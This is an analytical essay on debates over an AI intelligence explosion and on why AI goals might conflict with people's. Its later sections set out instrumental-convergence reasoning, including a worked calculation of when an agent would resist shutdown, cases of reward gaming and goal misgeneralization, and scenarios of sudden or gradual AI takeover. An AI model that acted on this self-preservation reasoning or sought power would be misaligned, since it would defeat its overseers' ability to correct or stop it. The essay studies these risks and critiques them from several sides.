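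Rationalists adopted Good's argument but set a lower threshold. In their version, an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that can do AI research about as well as current researchers, at a cost somebody will pay, rather than one that beats everyone at everything. A system slightly below that level makes human researchers faster, but one that reaches it can replace them, so the amount of AI research no longer depends on the number of capable people. Rationalists therefore expect a qualitative change somewhere near human level.

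### What gradual progress would look like

In his *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander begins with a world in which nothing special happens when computers reach human level. They gain two points a year on his imaginary scale of intelligence, where the village idiot is at 60, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. Computers therefore need twenty years to get from the village idiot to the average person and another fifty to reach Einstein. During those fifty years, some people are still smarter than the computers and can work with them as equals, test and retest their programming, and build institutions to deal with them. Alexander concedes that planning now would have little point in such a world, because people in later decades would be much better equipped to do it. If progress looks like this, the rationalists' focus on future systems is premature.

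He thinks the scale makes the range of human ability look too wide because humans drew it. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. The difference between the average human and Einstein came from ordinary variation and required no further evolution. His revised scale therefore puts the idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. Computers still gain two points a year, but they now go from the idiot to the average person in four years and reach Einstein one year later.

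How long evolution took to make a step is a poor guide to how hard that step would be for an engineer, since evolution was not directed at producing clever animals. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich also argues, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), that people pulled ahead of other apes mainly by passing knowledge to one another. If he is right, a small improvement in brains did not produce the whole difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist, and the biological record is weaker evidence of how fast a machine would cross the gap.

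Alexander's other evidence is the game of Go. In 1997 the best program needed an eleven-stone handicap to beat an eleven-year-old, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on even terms. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But Go is a single game with a clear winner, whereas language models have crossed the human range unevenly, passing people at some tasks years before others.

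The claim that machines will not stop at the human level is easier to defend. Human brains are limited by the size of the birth canal and by the energy people can get from food, and neither limit applies to a data center. Progress could still stall near the human level for another reason, such as AI systems learning from human writing, but anyone who expects a stall has to explain why it would happen.

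### Copies, speed and the last tenth of the work

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Training it takes months and a great deal of computing power, but copying it takes very little time, and each copy has all the knowledge of the original. A human researcher takes about twenty-five years to raise and educate, and can't be copied. Once the first AI could do a researcher's job, its owner could therefore quickly make as many copies as there were computers to run them.

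The owner of a human-level AI could also run it faster. Alexander supposes that someone builds one on hardware like AlphaGo's and then moves it to TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which was two hundred times as powerful. Even if the program had the same thoughts, it would have them two hundred times faster. A machine that, like Einstein, made one revolutionary discovery every five years would then make one about every nine days.

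This assumes that the time was spent thinking. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, and astronomers tested its prediction about starlight during the eclipse of 1919. No computer could have made that eclipse happen sooner. AI research depends less on the outside world than astronomy does, but its experiments use a lot of computing power, and running two hundred times as many experiments takes two hundred times as much computing power.

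A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law makes this more exact. If AI does a fraction p of the work and does it s times faster than people would, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI does half the work of a research project instantly. The project then goes twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. If AI does 90% instantly, the project goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. At 100%, people no longer limit the speed. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few steps, so AI could take over more and more of the research for years with only modest gains, then speed it up suddenly when the final human step is automated. This is probably the best reason to treat human level as a threshold. A sceptic could object that the last tenth of the work may be by far the hardest to automate, and that computing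 power or data may limit the speed once people no longer do.

### A toy model

Let I stand for the ability of an AI system that works on its own improvement, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^k.

The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent k sets how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. If k is 0, progress is steady regardless of ability, as on Alexander's slow scale. A system twice as able improves twice as fast if k is 1 and four times as fast if k is 2. The table assumes c = 1 and a starting ability of 1.

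| k | Ability at time t | At t = 0.1 | At t = 0.9 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.10 | 2.10 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.11 | 2.46 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 1.11 | 10 | no value: ability becomes infinite at t = 1 |

The model illustrates the dispute over the returns to research effort. Everyone in the debate can agree that cleverer systems would do better research and still disagree about k. The three systems are almost indistinguishable at t = 0.1, so someone who saw only the start could not tell which one was about to explode. The numbers are not forecasts, since the units are arbitrary. In the last row, the equation must stop applying before t = 1, because no real machine becomes infinitely able.

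Alexander's FAQ contains an example that behaves like the last row, although he describes it as exponential growth, which is the middle row. An AI makes forty breakthroughs a year, about one every nine days, and each breakthrough makes it 10% faster. The gaps between breakthroughs shrink until, by the end of March, it is making one every second. As the AI gets faster, breakthroughs come more often and each adds 10% of a larger total. But the example assumes that breakthroughs never get harder. If each one took 10% more work than the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, so breakthroughs would keep arriving every nine days and k would be 1. If each took 20% more work, the gaps would lengthen and k would be below 1.

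*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, makes the more basic complaint that forecasts of this kind assume a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence. The complaint is fair, since someone who recorded the logarithm of I in the middle row would see a straight line and report steady progress. Economists avoid some of the difficulty by choosing something they can measure. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a system to a given standard. By 2026, better methods alone had cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

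### Whether one project could pull ahead

Hanson accepted much of this reasoning in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. An economist, he had compared growth under hunting, farming and industry, and found that each change had made the world economy grow many times faster. He thought intelligent machines might bring another such change, after which the economy would double in weeks instead of years. But he did not believe that one project could do this alone. Growth had always come from many small improvements that people copied, bought and stole from one another, so no single farm or factory had left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky was imagining a small team whose unimpressive program became unstoppable within weeks or even hours, and Hanson wanted to know why the team's rivals would contribute so little in the meantime.

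Yudkowsky argued that people had invented writing, science and computers using brains of the same design, but an AI could redesign its own mind. He saw no reason to treat economic history as a guide to a process that had never occurred in it. Hanson distrusted this way of arguing because it relied on new concepts that nobody had tested on past cases, whereas his own growth rates at least came from data.

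In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed some support for his position from AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself and, after three days, overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol. Hanson was not persuaded, since a program that is good at Go does not compete with an economy.

Neither man predicted the following years very well. The leading models come from several companies that spend enormous sums and follow one another's methods closely, which looks more like what Hanson expected than like a small team with a secret. But Hanson also expected that people would have to assemble the huge stock of knowledge a capable machine needs piece by piece. Instead, a fairly simple training method applied to a vast amount of text supplied much of it. If Hanson is right about sharing, human level could still be a threshold for the economy as a whole, but a single system is less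 likely to get so far ahead that nothing else in the world can restrain it.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Keeping up the pace at which chips double in density takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady improvement. Thorstad also thinks that such an extraordinary prediction needs strong evidence, and that its proponents have mostly offered analogies.

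The chip figures also support the other side. Chip density kept doubling because companies kept hiring engineers, whose supply grows slowly. The number of AI systems doing research would grow as fast as people could buy computers or make the programs more efficient. Diminishing returns therefore defeat the argument only if the difficulty of research grows faster than the effort AI adds. The exponent k measures which of the two grows faster.

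Past evidence supports Thorstad. Cunningham and colleagues report that the equivalent of k is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI methods have not found it above 1 either, unless they include the feedback from AI to AI research. But that feedback is new, and we can't tell how strong it will be from past research done by people.

World economic history suggests that k can also change. Alexander notes that the world economy took about a thousand years to double after AD 1, then about five hundred, then about three hundred. Doubling times keep shrinking like this when k is above 1. But they stopped shrinking in the twentieth century. A common explanation is that people began to spend their growing wealth on things other than having more children, so more wealth no longer meant more people to have ideas. An AI that could do research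 would restore that link, because its owners could turn money into researchers directly.

### Speed limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known recent case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI methods might improve very quickly, but they think that what matters is how people use AI, and that real-world conditions limit this. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further, but this took more than two decades because companies cannot let unsafe cars crash over and over. Drug trials and economic policies are slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor add that fashion has often held AI research back, that AI developers already use AI heavily, and that automation of their work will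 probably increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his fellow forecasters reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the twenty years spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently current systems learn from data. They add that nobody has shown this inefficiency must persist. They agree that there will be no single moment when AI crosses the threshold. Their own model of an intelligence explosion is continuous, but they note that continuous growth can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

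The comparison with teenagers slightly overstates the case, because a seventeen-year-old has already had seventeen years of practice at seeing and moving. But it does show that learning to drive need not take millions of miles once those skills are in place. The reply is weaker on drug trials, because a cleverer researcher can choose better drugs to test but cannot make a patient's disease progress faster. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about medicine and wrong about AI research, where most experiments run on computers. If so, AI systems would become very capable while the world had barely begun to use them.

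Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that in many fields humans already perform close to the best possible level. They predicted that AI would not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people, because elections depend partly on chance and nobody can forecast them perfectly. They said the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should be at the human level. In 1980, someone looking for the limit of political forecasting would have pointed to professional pundits. Since then, researchers have found unusually good amateurs, put them into teams and given them better tools, and each step has improved the forecasts.

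The podcaster Dwarkesh also separates ability from its effects in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He observes that physicists do not run the world, and that presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority, not because they reason better than everyone else. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, with no single AI outthinking the rest of humanity. A commenter replied that this was not very reassuring, because an AI that can copy itself and share what it has learned is already a collective.

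### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence is one quantity

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks all these arguments go wrong by describing systems as more or less intelligent. In a 2022 letter, he defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, a basketball play that is clever for a team that wants to win is stupid for one that wants to lose. He concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that people should expect better and better gadgets but no superintelligence. Psychologists do measure a general factor, called g, that links a person's scores on different mental tests. Pinker compared it to horsepower, a meaningful number that does not explain how a car moves.

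In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his objections. He said that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an all-knowing machine. He argued that real intelligent systems are mechanisms that solve some problems and not others, and that they can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

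Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the plain sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that he needs nothing more philosophical than that. He reminded Pinker of their earlier exchange about GPT-3, which in 2022 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander had predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, Pinker had doubted it, and the next model answered correctly. Alexander grants that progress must level off eventually but sees no argument that it will do so just below human ability.

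Alexander also offered evidence that ability behaves somewhat like a single quantity. Researchers have found something like g in rats and in primates. The computer scientists Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming. The research group Epoch combines many such tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For readers who still thought the concept too vague, Alexander cited a spoof paper from 2017 with a mock proof that no machine could be larger than a human, because size has no single meaning. A snake may be long but thin, and a bubble wide but hollow. Yet a cruise ship is larger than a person, so an imprecise concept can still allow comparisons.

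The 80% figure supports a weaker conclusion than Alexander draws from it. Companies train each new model on more data of almost every kind, so its scores would tend to rise together even if the skills had nothing else in common. The figure shows that skills have improved together under present methods, which may be enough for a forecast.

Pinker also concedes more than he seems to want to with his horsepower comparison. Horsepower does not explain how a car moves, but engineers can measure and increase it, and nobody thinks a car can have only as much power as one horse. But a car with a thousand horsepower still cannot fly, and Pinker could argue that a very capable language model would likewise be unable to do some things. Alexander answers that a system that keeps improving will eventually beat people even at the things it does worst.

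Pinker (2026) continued the exchange with a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November. Robbins (2026) then judged the two men in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Robbins gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, but took half of it back because he had needed fifty pages. Robbins also asked "Smarter at what?" about Alexander's smarter machine.

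The threshold argument requires human-level ability only at AI research. An intelligence explosion could begin with a system that was mediocre at basketball, diplomacy and writing sonnets, provided that it could improve its successors. Pinker's point would then apply to those successors, which might not get better at anything except AI research.

Alexander's 2016 FAQ extrapolated the speed of computers, but in 2026 he argued mainly from the measured improvement of systems that anyone could use. In 2023 Pinker complained that people worried about AI had come "unmoored" from real AI and were piling one dubious assumption on another (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). This is partly true of the early case, which also included Yudkowsky's and Hanson's arguments from brains, evolution and economic history.

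This makes his case easier to check and answers Pinker's charge. But it shows only that AI will pass human level and keep improving if progress continues at its present rate, as in the slow-progress scenario that Alexander once used as a contrast. To argue for an explosion, he still needs the feedback.

### AI research by AI in 2026

By 2026 there was some direct evidence about the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues report that surveys and benchmarks suggest AI systems are increasingly useful for discovering better AI methods. But they consider the share of technical advances that AI produces one of the biggest unknowns, and they ask AI companies to measure and publish it.

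Automating a large share of a company's research need not greatly speed up its progress. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the overall gain would be only about 33%, by Amdahl's law. If progress did not double at that point, that would be weak evidence about what would happen when AI did 90% or 100% of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. In their basic model, better methods lead to further improvements in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Each effect has a strength, called an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. AI progress speeds up without any extra people or computers if

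a + (b × d) > 1,

where a is the direct effect of existing methods on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of more capable AI on that discovery, and d is the effect of better methods on AI's capability. The sum on the left does the same job as k in the toy model.

As an invented example, let a and d both be 0.5. If b is 0.8, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If b rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. So a moderate increase in how useful AI is to researchers can push the total above 1, although nobody at the company would notice anything special on the day it happened.

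Using real data in the model, Cunningham and colleagues found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since AI companies began using coding agents. Over ten points, gains of 15% per point would make research four times as productive, while gains of 9% would make it about 2.4 times as productive. By this estimate, acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but there is ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

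The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and people judge this badly. In an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities and where Cunningham works, experienced programmers using the tools of early 2025 believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at judging how much the tools help.

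The elasticities could also fall again. AI might do every part of research except choosing which problems are worth working on, in which case people would still limit the pace of progress. Experiments also need computing power. Past improvements in AI methods have depended on having more of it each year, and companies may not be able to find the electricity or money to keep adding it. Progress could then accelerate for a while and slow down, though Cunningham and colleagues think even a temporary acceleration would be remarkable.

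They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones, which makes Pinker's objection more precise. An AI might become extremely good at making other AI systems cheaper to train while its successors improved much more slowly at medicine, law or running a business. AI research would have passed a threshold, but most people outside the companies might see little change for some time.

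## Why the danger is placed in the system's own goals

Even a machine that could do all of a company's AI research might be only a powerful tool, and people have always found harmful uses for powerful tools. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a 2021 reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu, Alexander compared current AI to electricity, which powers the fences and cameras of prison camps and put lamplighters out of work. Current AI can likewise do harm by making wrongdoers more efficient or workers unnecessary. He thought superintelligence was a different kind of problem because it would be "an entirely new class of actor, whose ethics we have only partial control over".

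An actor with its own goals is not necessarily dangerous, since its goals might be good or it might be too weak to do much harm. Rationalists therefore have to explain why a capable system might have goals that nobody intended, and why those goals would bring it into conflict with people.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom thought a machine could be superhumanly intelligent in this sense and want nothing except to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He therefore rejected the hope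 that any machine clever enough to threaten people would also be wise enough not to. The young Yudkowsky had believed something like this.

Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Even if, as some philosophers think, anyone who fully understood morality would feel moved to act on it, a machine with that understanding might be moved more by its desire to count sand. Or a machine might be a superb planner but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths.

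The orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. Neither claim shows that companies will build such an agent. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks it fair to suspect that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. Bostrom also guessed that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values. Language models make that guess look doubtful, since they learn a good deal about human morality from the enormous amount of human writing they are trained on. The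 thesis removes one reason for confidence, but showing that things are likely to go wrong takes a separate argument.

### How training could produce the wrong goal

Yudkowsky and Soares base that argument on how companies make AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that training adjusts a model's billions of numbers until its outputs are good, but nobody writes a goal into those numbers or can read one from them.

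Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for energy. That taste led them to the right food at the time. Their descendants, who have far more control over what they eat, invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, a company that trains a model to win people's approval might get a model that wants something only loosely connected with people's welfare. Nobody would notice until the model had enough power to get what it wanted in some other way, for example by drugging people so that they expressed happiness.

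Researchers have seen small versions of this in simple systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few visibly dry tomato plants. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another case, the designers wanted an agent to open chests and rewarded it for doing so, but the agent also learned to value the keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the reward during training.

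Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophes. Any current language model can explain why someone who hoards keys has missed the point of the game. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test more drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligence with that sole aim, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

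Thorstad's experiment shows that designers no longer need to anticipate and write down every exception. It is weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a system that understood morality but had other goals could give the same answer. His better argument is that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that gives slightly too much weight to whether people drink green tea is misaligned but nothing to fear. To threaten humanity, a system would have to value something so much, or people so little, that it would accept humanity's complete loss of power to achieve its goals. Thorstad says no known example of misgeneralization comes close to that.

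### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Rationalists reply that a system can come into conflict with people without hating them or having an especially sinister goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies. He illustrated them in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It could play better with more computing power and with money for tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist an owner who tried to make it enjoy checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

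Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources.

Suppose an agent has a 0.9 probability of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 0.2 probability if someone switches it off, since somebody else might finish the job. If success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, then running is worth 0.9 and being off is worth 0.2, so the agent prefers to keep running. It doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence to have this preference. The same calculation applies whether the goal is to prove theorems or to make coffee, because it depends only on the probability and value of success.

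A preference for running does not yet give the agent a reason to resist. Suppose that an attempt to prevent the shutdown would succeed with probability q, and that trying has a cost c, which includes any harm to people that the agent cares about. Resisting is then worth 0.2 + 0.7q − c, and the agent does better by resisting only if

0.7q > c.

If q is 0.05, a loss of 0.04 is enough to deter the agent. If q is 0.95, it will accept any loss below 0.665. The same agent with the same goal could therefore let people switch it off while it is weak and resist once it is strong. This is one of the main reasons rationalists pay more attention to future systems than to present ones.

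### What breaks the inference

Small changes to the agent can remove its reason to keep running, or even reverse it.

| Agent | Value of running | Value of being off | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an unfinished task | 0.9 | 0.2 | To keep running |
| Has finished its only task and knows it | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Has finished, is 99% sure of it, and could check | nearly 1 | 0.99 | To keep running, very slightly |
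| Has an unfinished task, and values obeying an order to stop at 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | To stop |

The second agent cares only about its present task. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and a machine that wanted only one cup of coffee would have no reason to keep running after getting it. But he suggests that even a modest goal might not make an agent stop. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recount them, because it could never be completely certain of the number. This argument holds only if further checking sacrifices nothing else the agent cares about. The third agent gains less than 0.01 by staying on, so even a slight dislike of disobeying people would outweigh that.

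The fourth agent gets a bonus for letting people correct it, but the size of the bonus is a problem. At 0.8, the agent does better if people order it to stop than if they leave it alone, so it has a reason to alarm them into giving the order. At exactly 0.7, it is indifferent and has no reason to keep its off switch working. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues examined this difficulty in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, and did not find a fully satisfactory solution. Russell has suggested making the agent uncertain about what people want. If someone reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the agent is doing something wrong, and an agent that wants what people want would let them press it. This works as long as the agent thinks people know something it doesn't.

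These exceptions show that an agent need not resist, so the conclusion depends on which kind of agent companies build. An employee who stopped for good after each small task would be of little use, and a company that wants a machine to run a project for months has to give it something like a long-term goal. The company can still try to give staying under control a higher priority than that goal.

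### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent, and he asked why anyone should build an agent at all. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought a far more intelligent program could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some purpose, then explain the action and its likely results to a person, who could ignore the advice. An agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action itself.

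Yudkowsky replied that a person can check a driving route but could not check a superintelligence's plan for, say, a new kind of medicine. If nobody can tell a good plan from a disastrous one, people who follow the program's advice depend on its aims almost as much as if it had acted alone. Others objected on economic grounds that a tool has to wait for a person at every step, so a company that lets its program act will beat one that doesn't.

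The economic objection has turned out to be right. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that a language model isn't particularly agentic on its own. But a developer can place it in a larger program that prompts the model for a plan, carries out the steps and reports the results so the model can revise the plan. Tarsney expects people to build such agents even if intelligence doesn't require agency, because systems that work alone can replace human labour. Companies now sell these systems widely, and customers often turn a tool into an agent just by giving it access to a computer.

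Karnofsky was still right that people could build a capable system without making it act in the world. The first widely used language models only answered questions. People can still decide what a model may control and which of its actions need approval, but they can't count on everyone else to make the same decision, which weakens his proposal as a reason to stop worrying. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy and made AI risk one of its priorities.

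### Machines without drives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people attribute animal psychology to machines. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to survive and dominate because they evolved as social animals that competed for food and mates. In their view, intelligence does not produce these drives by itself, so an AI would lack them unless someone put them in. Pinker makes the same argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he says that intelligence and the wish to conquer are separate traits, and that humans have both because of natural selection.

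Bostrom agrees with nearly all of this. His paper begins by warning against expecting human passions in machines, and he dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have an instrumental reason to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive. Similarly, the agent in the off-switch example has no urge to live.

LeCun made a stronger argument in a 2019 online debate with Russell. Russell said that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to stay switched on, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answered that people clever enough to build such a robot would know not to give it a single objective without safeguards, and that they would fix whatever went wrong with the early versions. Omohundro's position is closer to LeCun's than it first appears, because he defined his drives as tendencies that would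 be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His remedy for the chess robot was to give it cooperative goals and to create laws that restrain machines as human laws restrain criminals.

LeCun and the rationalists therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to counteract these tendencies. LeCun pictures a designer who writes down objectives and adds safeguards. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training, a company can reward safe behaviour but cannot write an objective into the machine and know that the machine has it. LeCun's hope of fixing early versions also assumes that early mistakes will be small enough for people to survive.

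Omohundro's argument applies to a machine that plans actions in the real world and whose model of that world includes its own plug. Existing chess programs aren't counterexamples, because they search only over moves on the board and can't take being unplugged into account.

### Philosophers against instrumental convergence

Gallow's criticism is more damaging, because he grants that a superintelligence would have goals and asks what follows from that. He first separates two claims that Bostrom conflates. Great wealth or power might be useful to a machine, but it doesn't follow that the machine would be rational to pursue them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful and still isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take up his life and probably fail. In the shutdown example, 0.7 measures how useful it is for the machine to stay on, and c is the cost of making sure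 it does. People often say c would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so they are making an assumption about the machine's desires after insisting that its desires could be anything.

Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are random, with each possible future scored independently of the others. In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the first is acquiring resources and the second is dancing the Macarena. He finds only three biases. Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve its desires, and actions that give it more choices later.

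The third bias is towards options that leave more choices for later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, and each of the five is equally likely to be its favourite, there is an 80% chance that it will wait. Gallow shows that this bias is different from a desire to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, after which, if it survives, it faces the same choice again. The bias favours roulette because it offers more choices later.

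Gallow proves that rationality alone does not produce most of the goals on Bostrom's list. But the random desires he considers are very unlike the goals anyone would give a machine. An agent that wants to prove theorems will give a high rating to almost every future in which it proves many of them, and those futures have a lot in common, including a working computer. Bostrom's conclusion is more plausible for ambitious goals like this than for desires in general. Gallow could accept this, since he thinks the next step is to find out what desires AI systems are likely to have, if any.

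Other researchers have tried to prove that machines would seek power. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. They proved that for most ways of assigning the rewards, the agent does best by keeping its options open. In their model, being switched off is a single state that the agent can never leave, so for most rewards the agent does best by avoiding it.

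Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which the "off" state is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most distributions favour going there. If real agents would behave like this, people could remove the danger by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is another way of being off, counting states was never a good guide to what agents will do. Thorstad also objects that "most" refers to ways of shuffling the rewards, and the number of these that favour an action is weak evidence of how often training will produce an agent that takes it.

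Philosophers disagree even about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler's *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it need not. On this view, an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. But an agent deciding whether to let someone change its goal still has the goal, and can foresee that the change will make success less likely. This seems to give it a reason to refuse, and the same reason underlies Gallow's second bias. Bostrom accepts some exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

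Tarsney defends part of the original claim. He shows that power, in several formal senses, is useful for most possible goals, but he also proves that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Money, for example, helps someone who wants to build things but may be useless to someone who wants to be forgiven. Tarsney finds that the prediction that agents will seek power becomes more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. So the argument is weakest for the limited choices that AI systems usually face and strongest for the very powerful systems that rationalists worry about. Tarsney isn't sure how much weight to give the wider case for catastrophe, partly because aligning such systems may turn out not to be hard.

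### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Rationalists who accept all of this still disagree about how people would lose control. Yudkowsky has usually imagined it happening suddenly. In a 2022 post on LessWrong, he described an AI that gives no sign of its intentions while it designs microscopic machines, which then kill everyone on Earth at the same moment. He doesn't claim to know it would happen this way. He and Soares compare the situation to a game against the chess program Stockfish, which everyone can predict will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

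However, Stockfish starts with as many pieces as its opponent. A decent club player should beat it if it starts without its queen and both rooks. An AI would start with no army, no factories and no legal right to own anything, so Yudkowsky needs to explain how it could get what it lacked before anyone noticed.

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, described to the podcaster Daniel Filan a scenario in which people hand over control voluntarily and "the world will gradually drift off the rails." Because AI systems work so cheaply and well, companies and governments gradually give them nearly all the thinking that matters, including the running of most armies. Christiano compares the systems to bad employees, with ten of them for every human being. People come to resemble a very rich man who gives orders to his subordinates, but nothing ever happens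 and he can't work out whom to blame.

People might notice the drift and still be unable to reverse it. Nobody else could do the work as efficiently, and any country that took it back from the AI systems would fall behind the others. Eventually the systems would also be strong enough to refuse. Christiano thinks trying to switch everything off at that stage could lead to violence, but his best guess is that people won't push back very hard.

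Christiano expected the "gradual" change to take one to five years, from the point when AI doubled what people could produce to the point when human labour was essentially obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. Christiano was also less pessimistic than Yudkowsky overall, and guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made humanity's future 10% or 20% worse on average.

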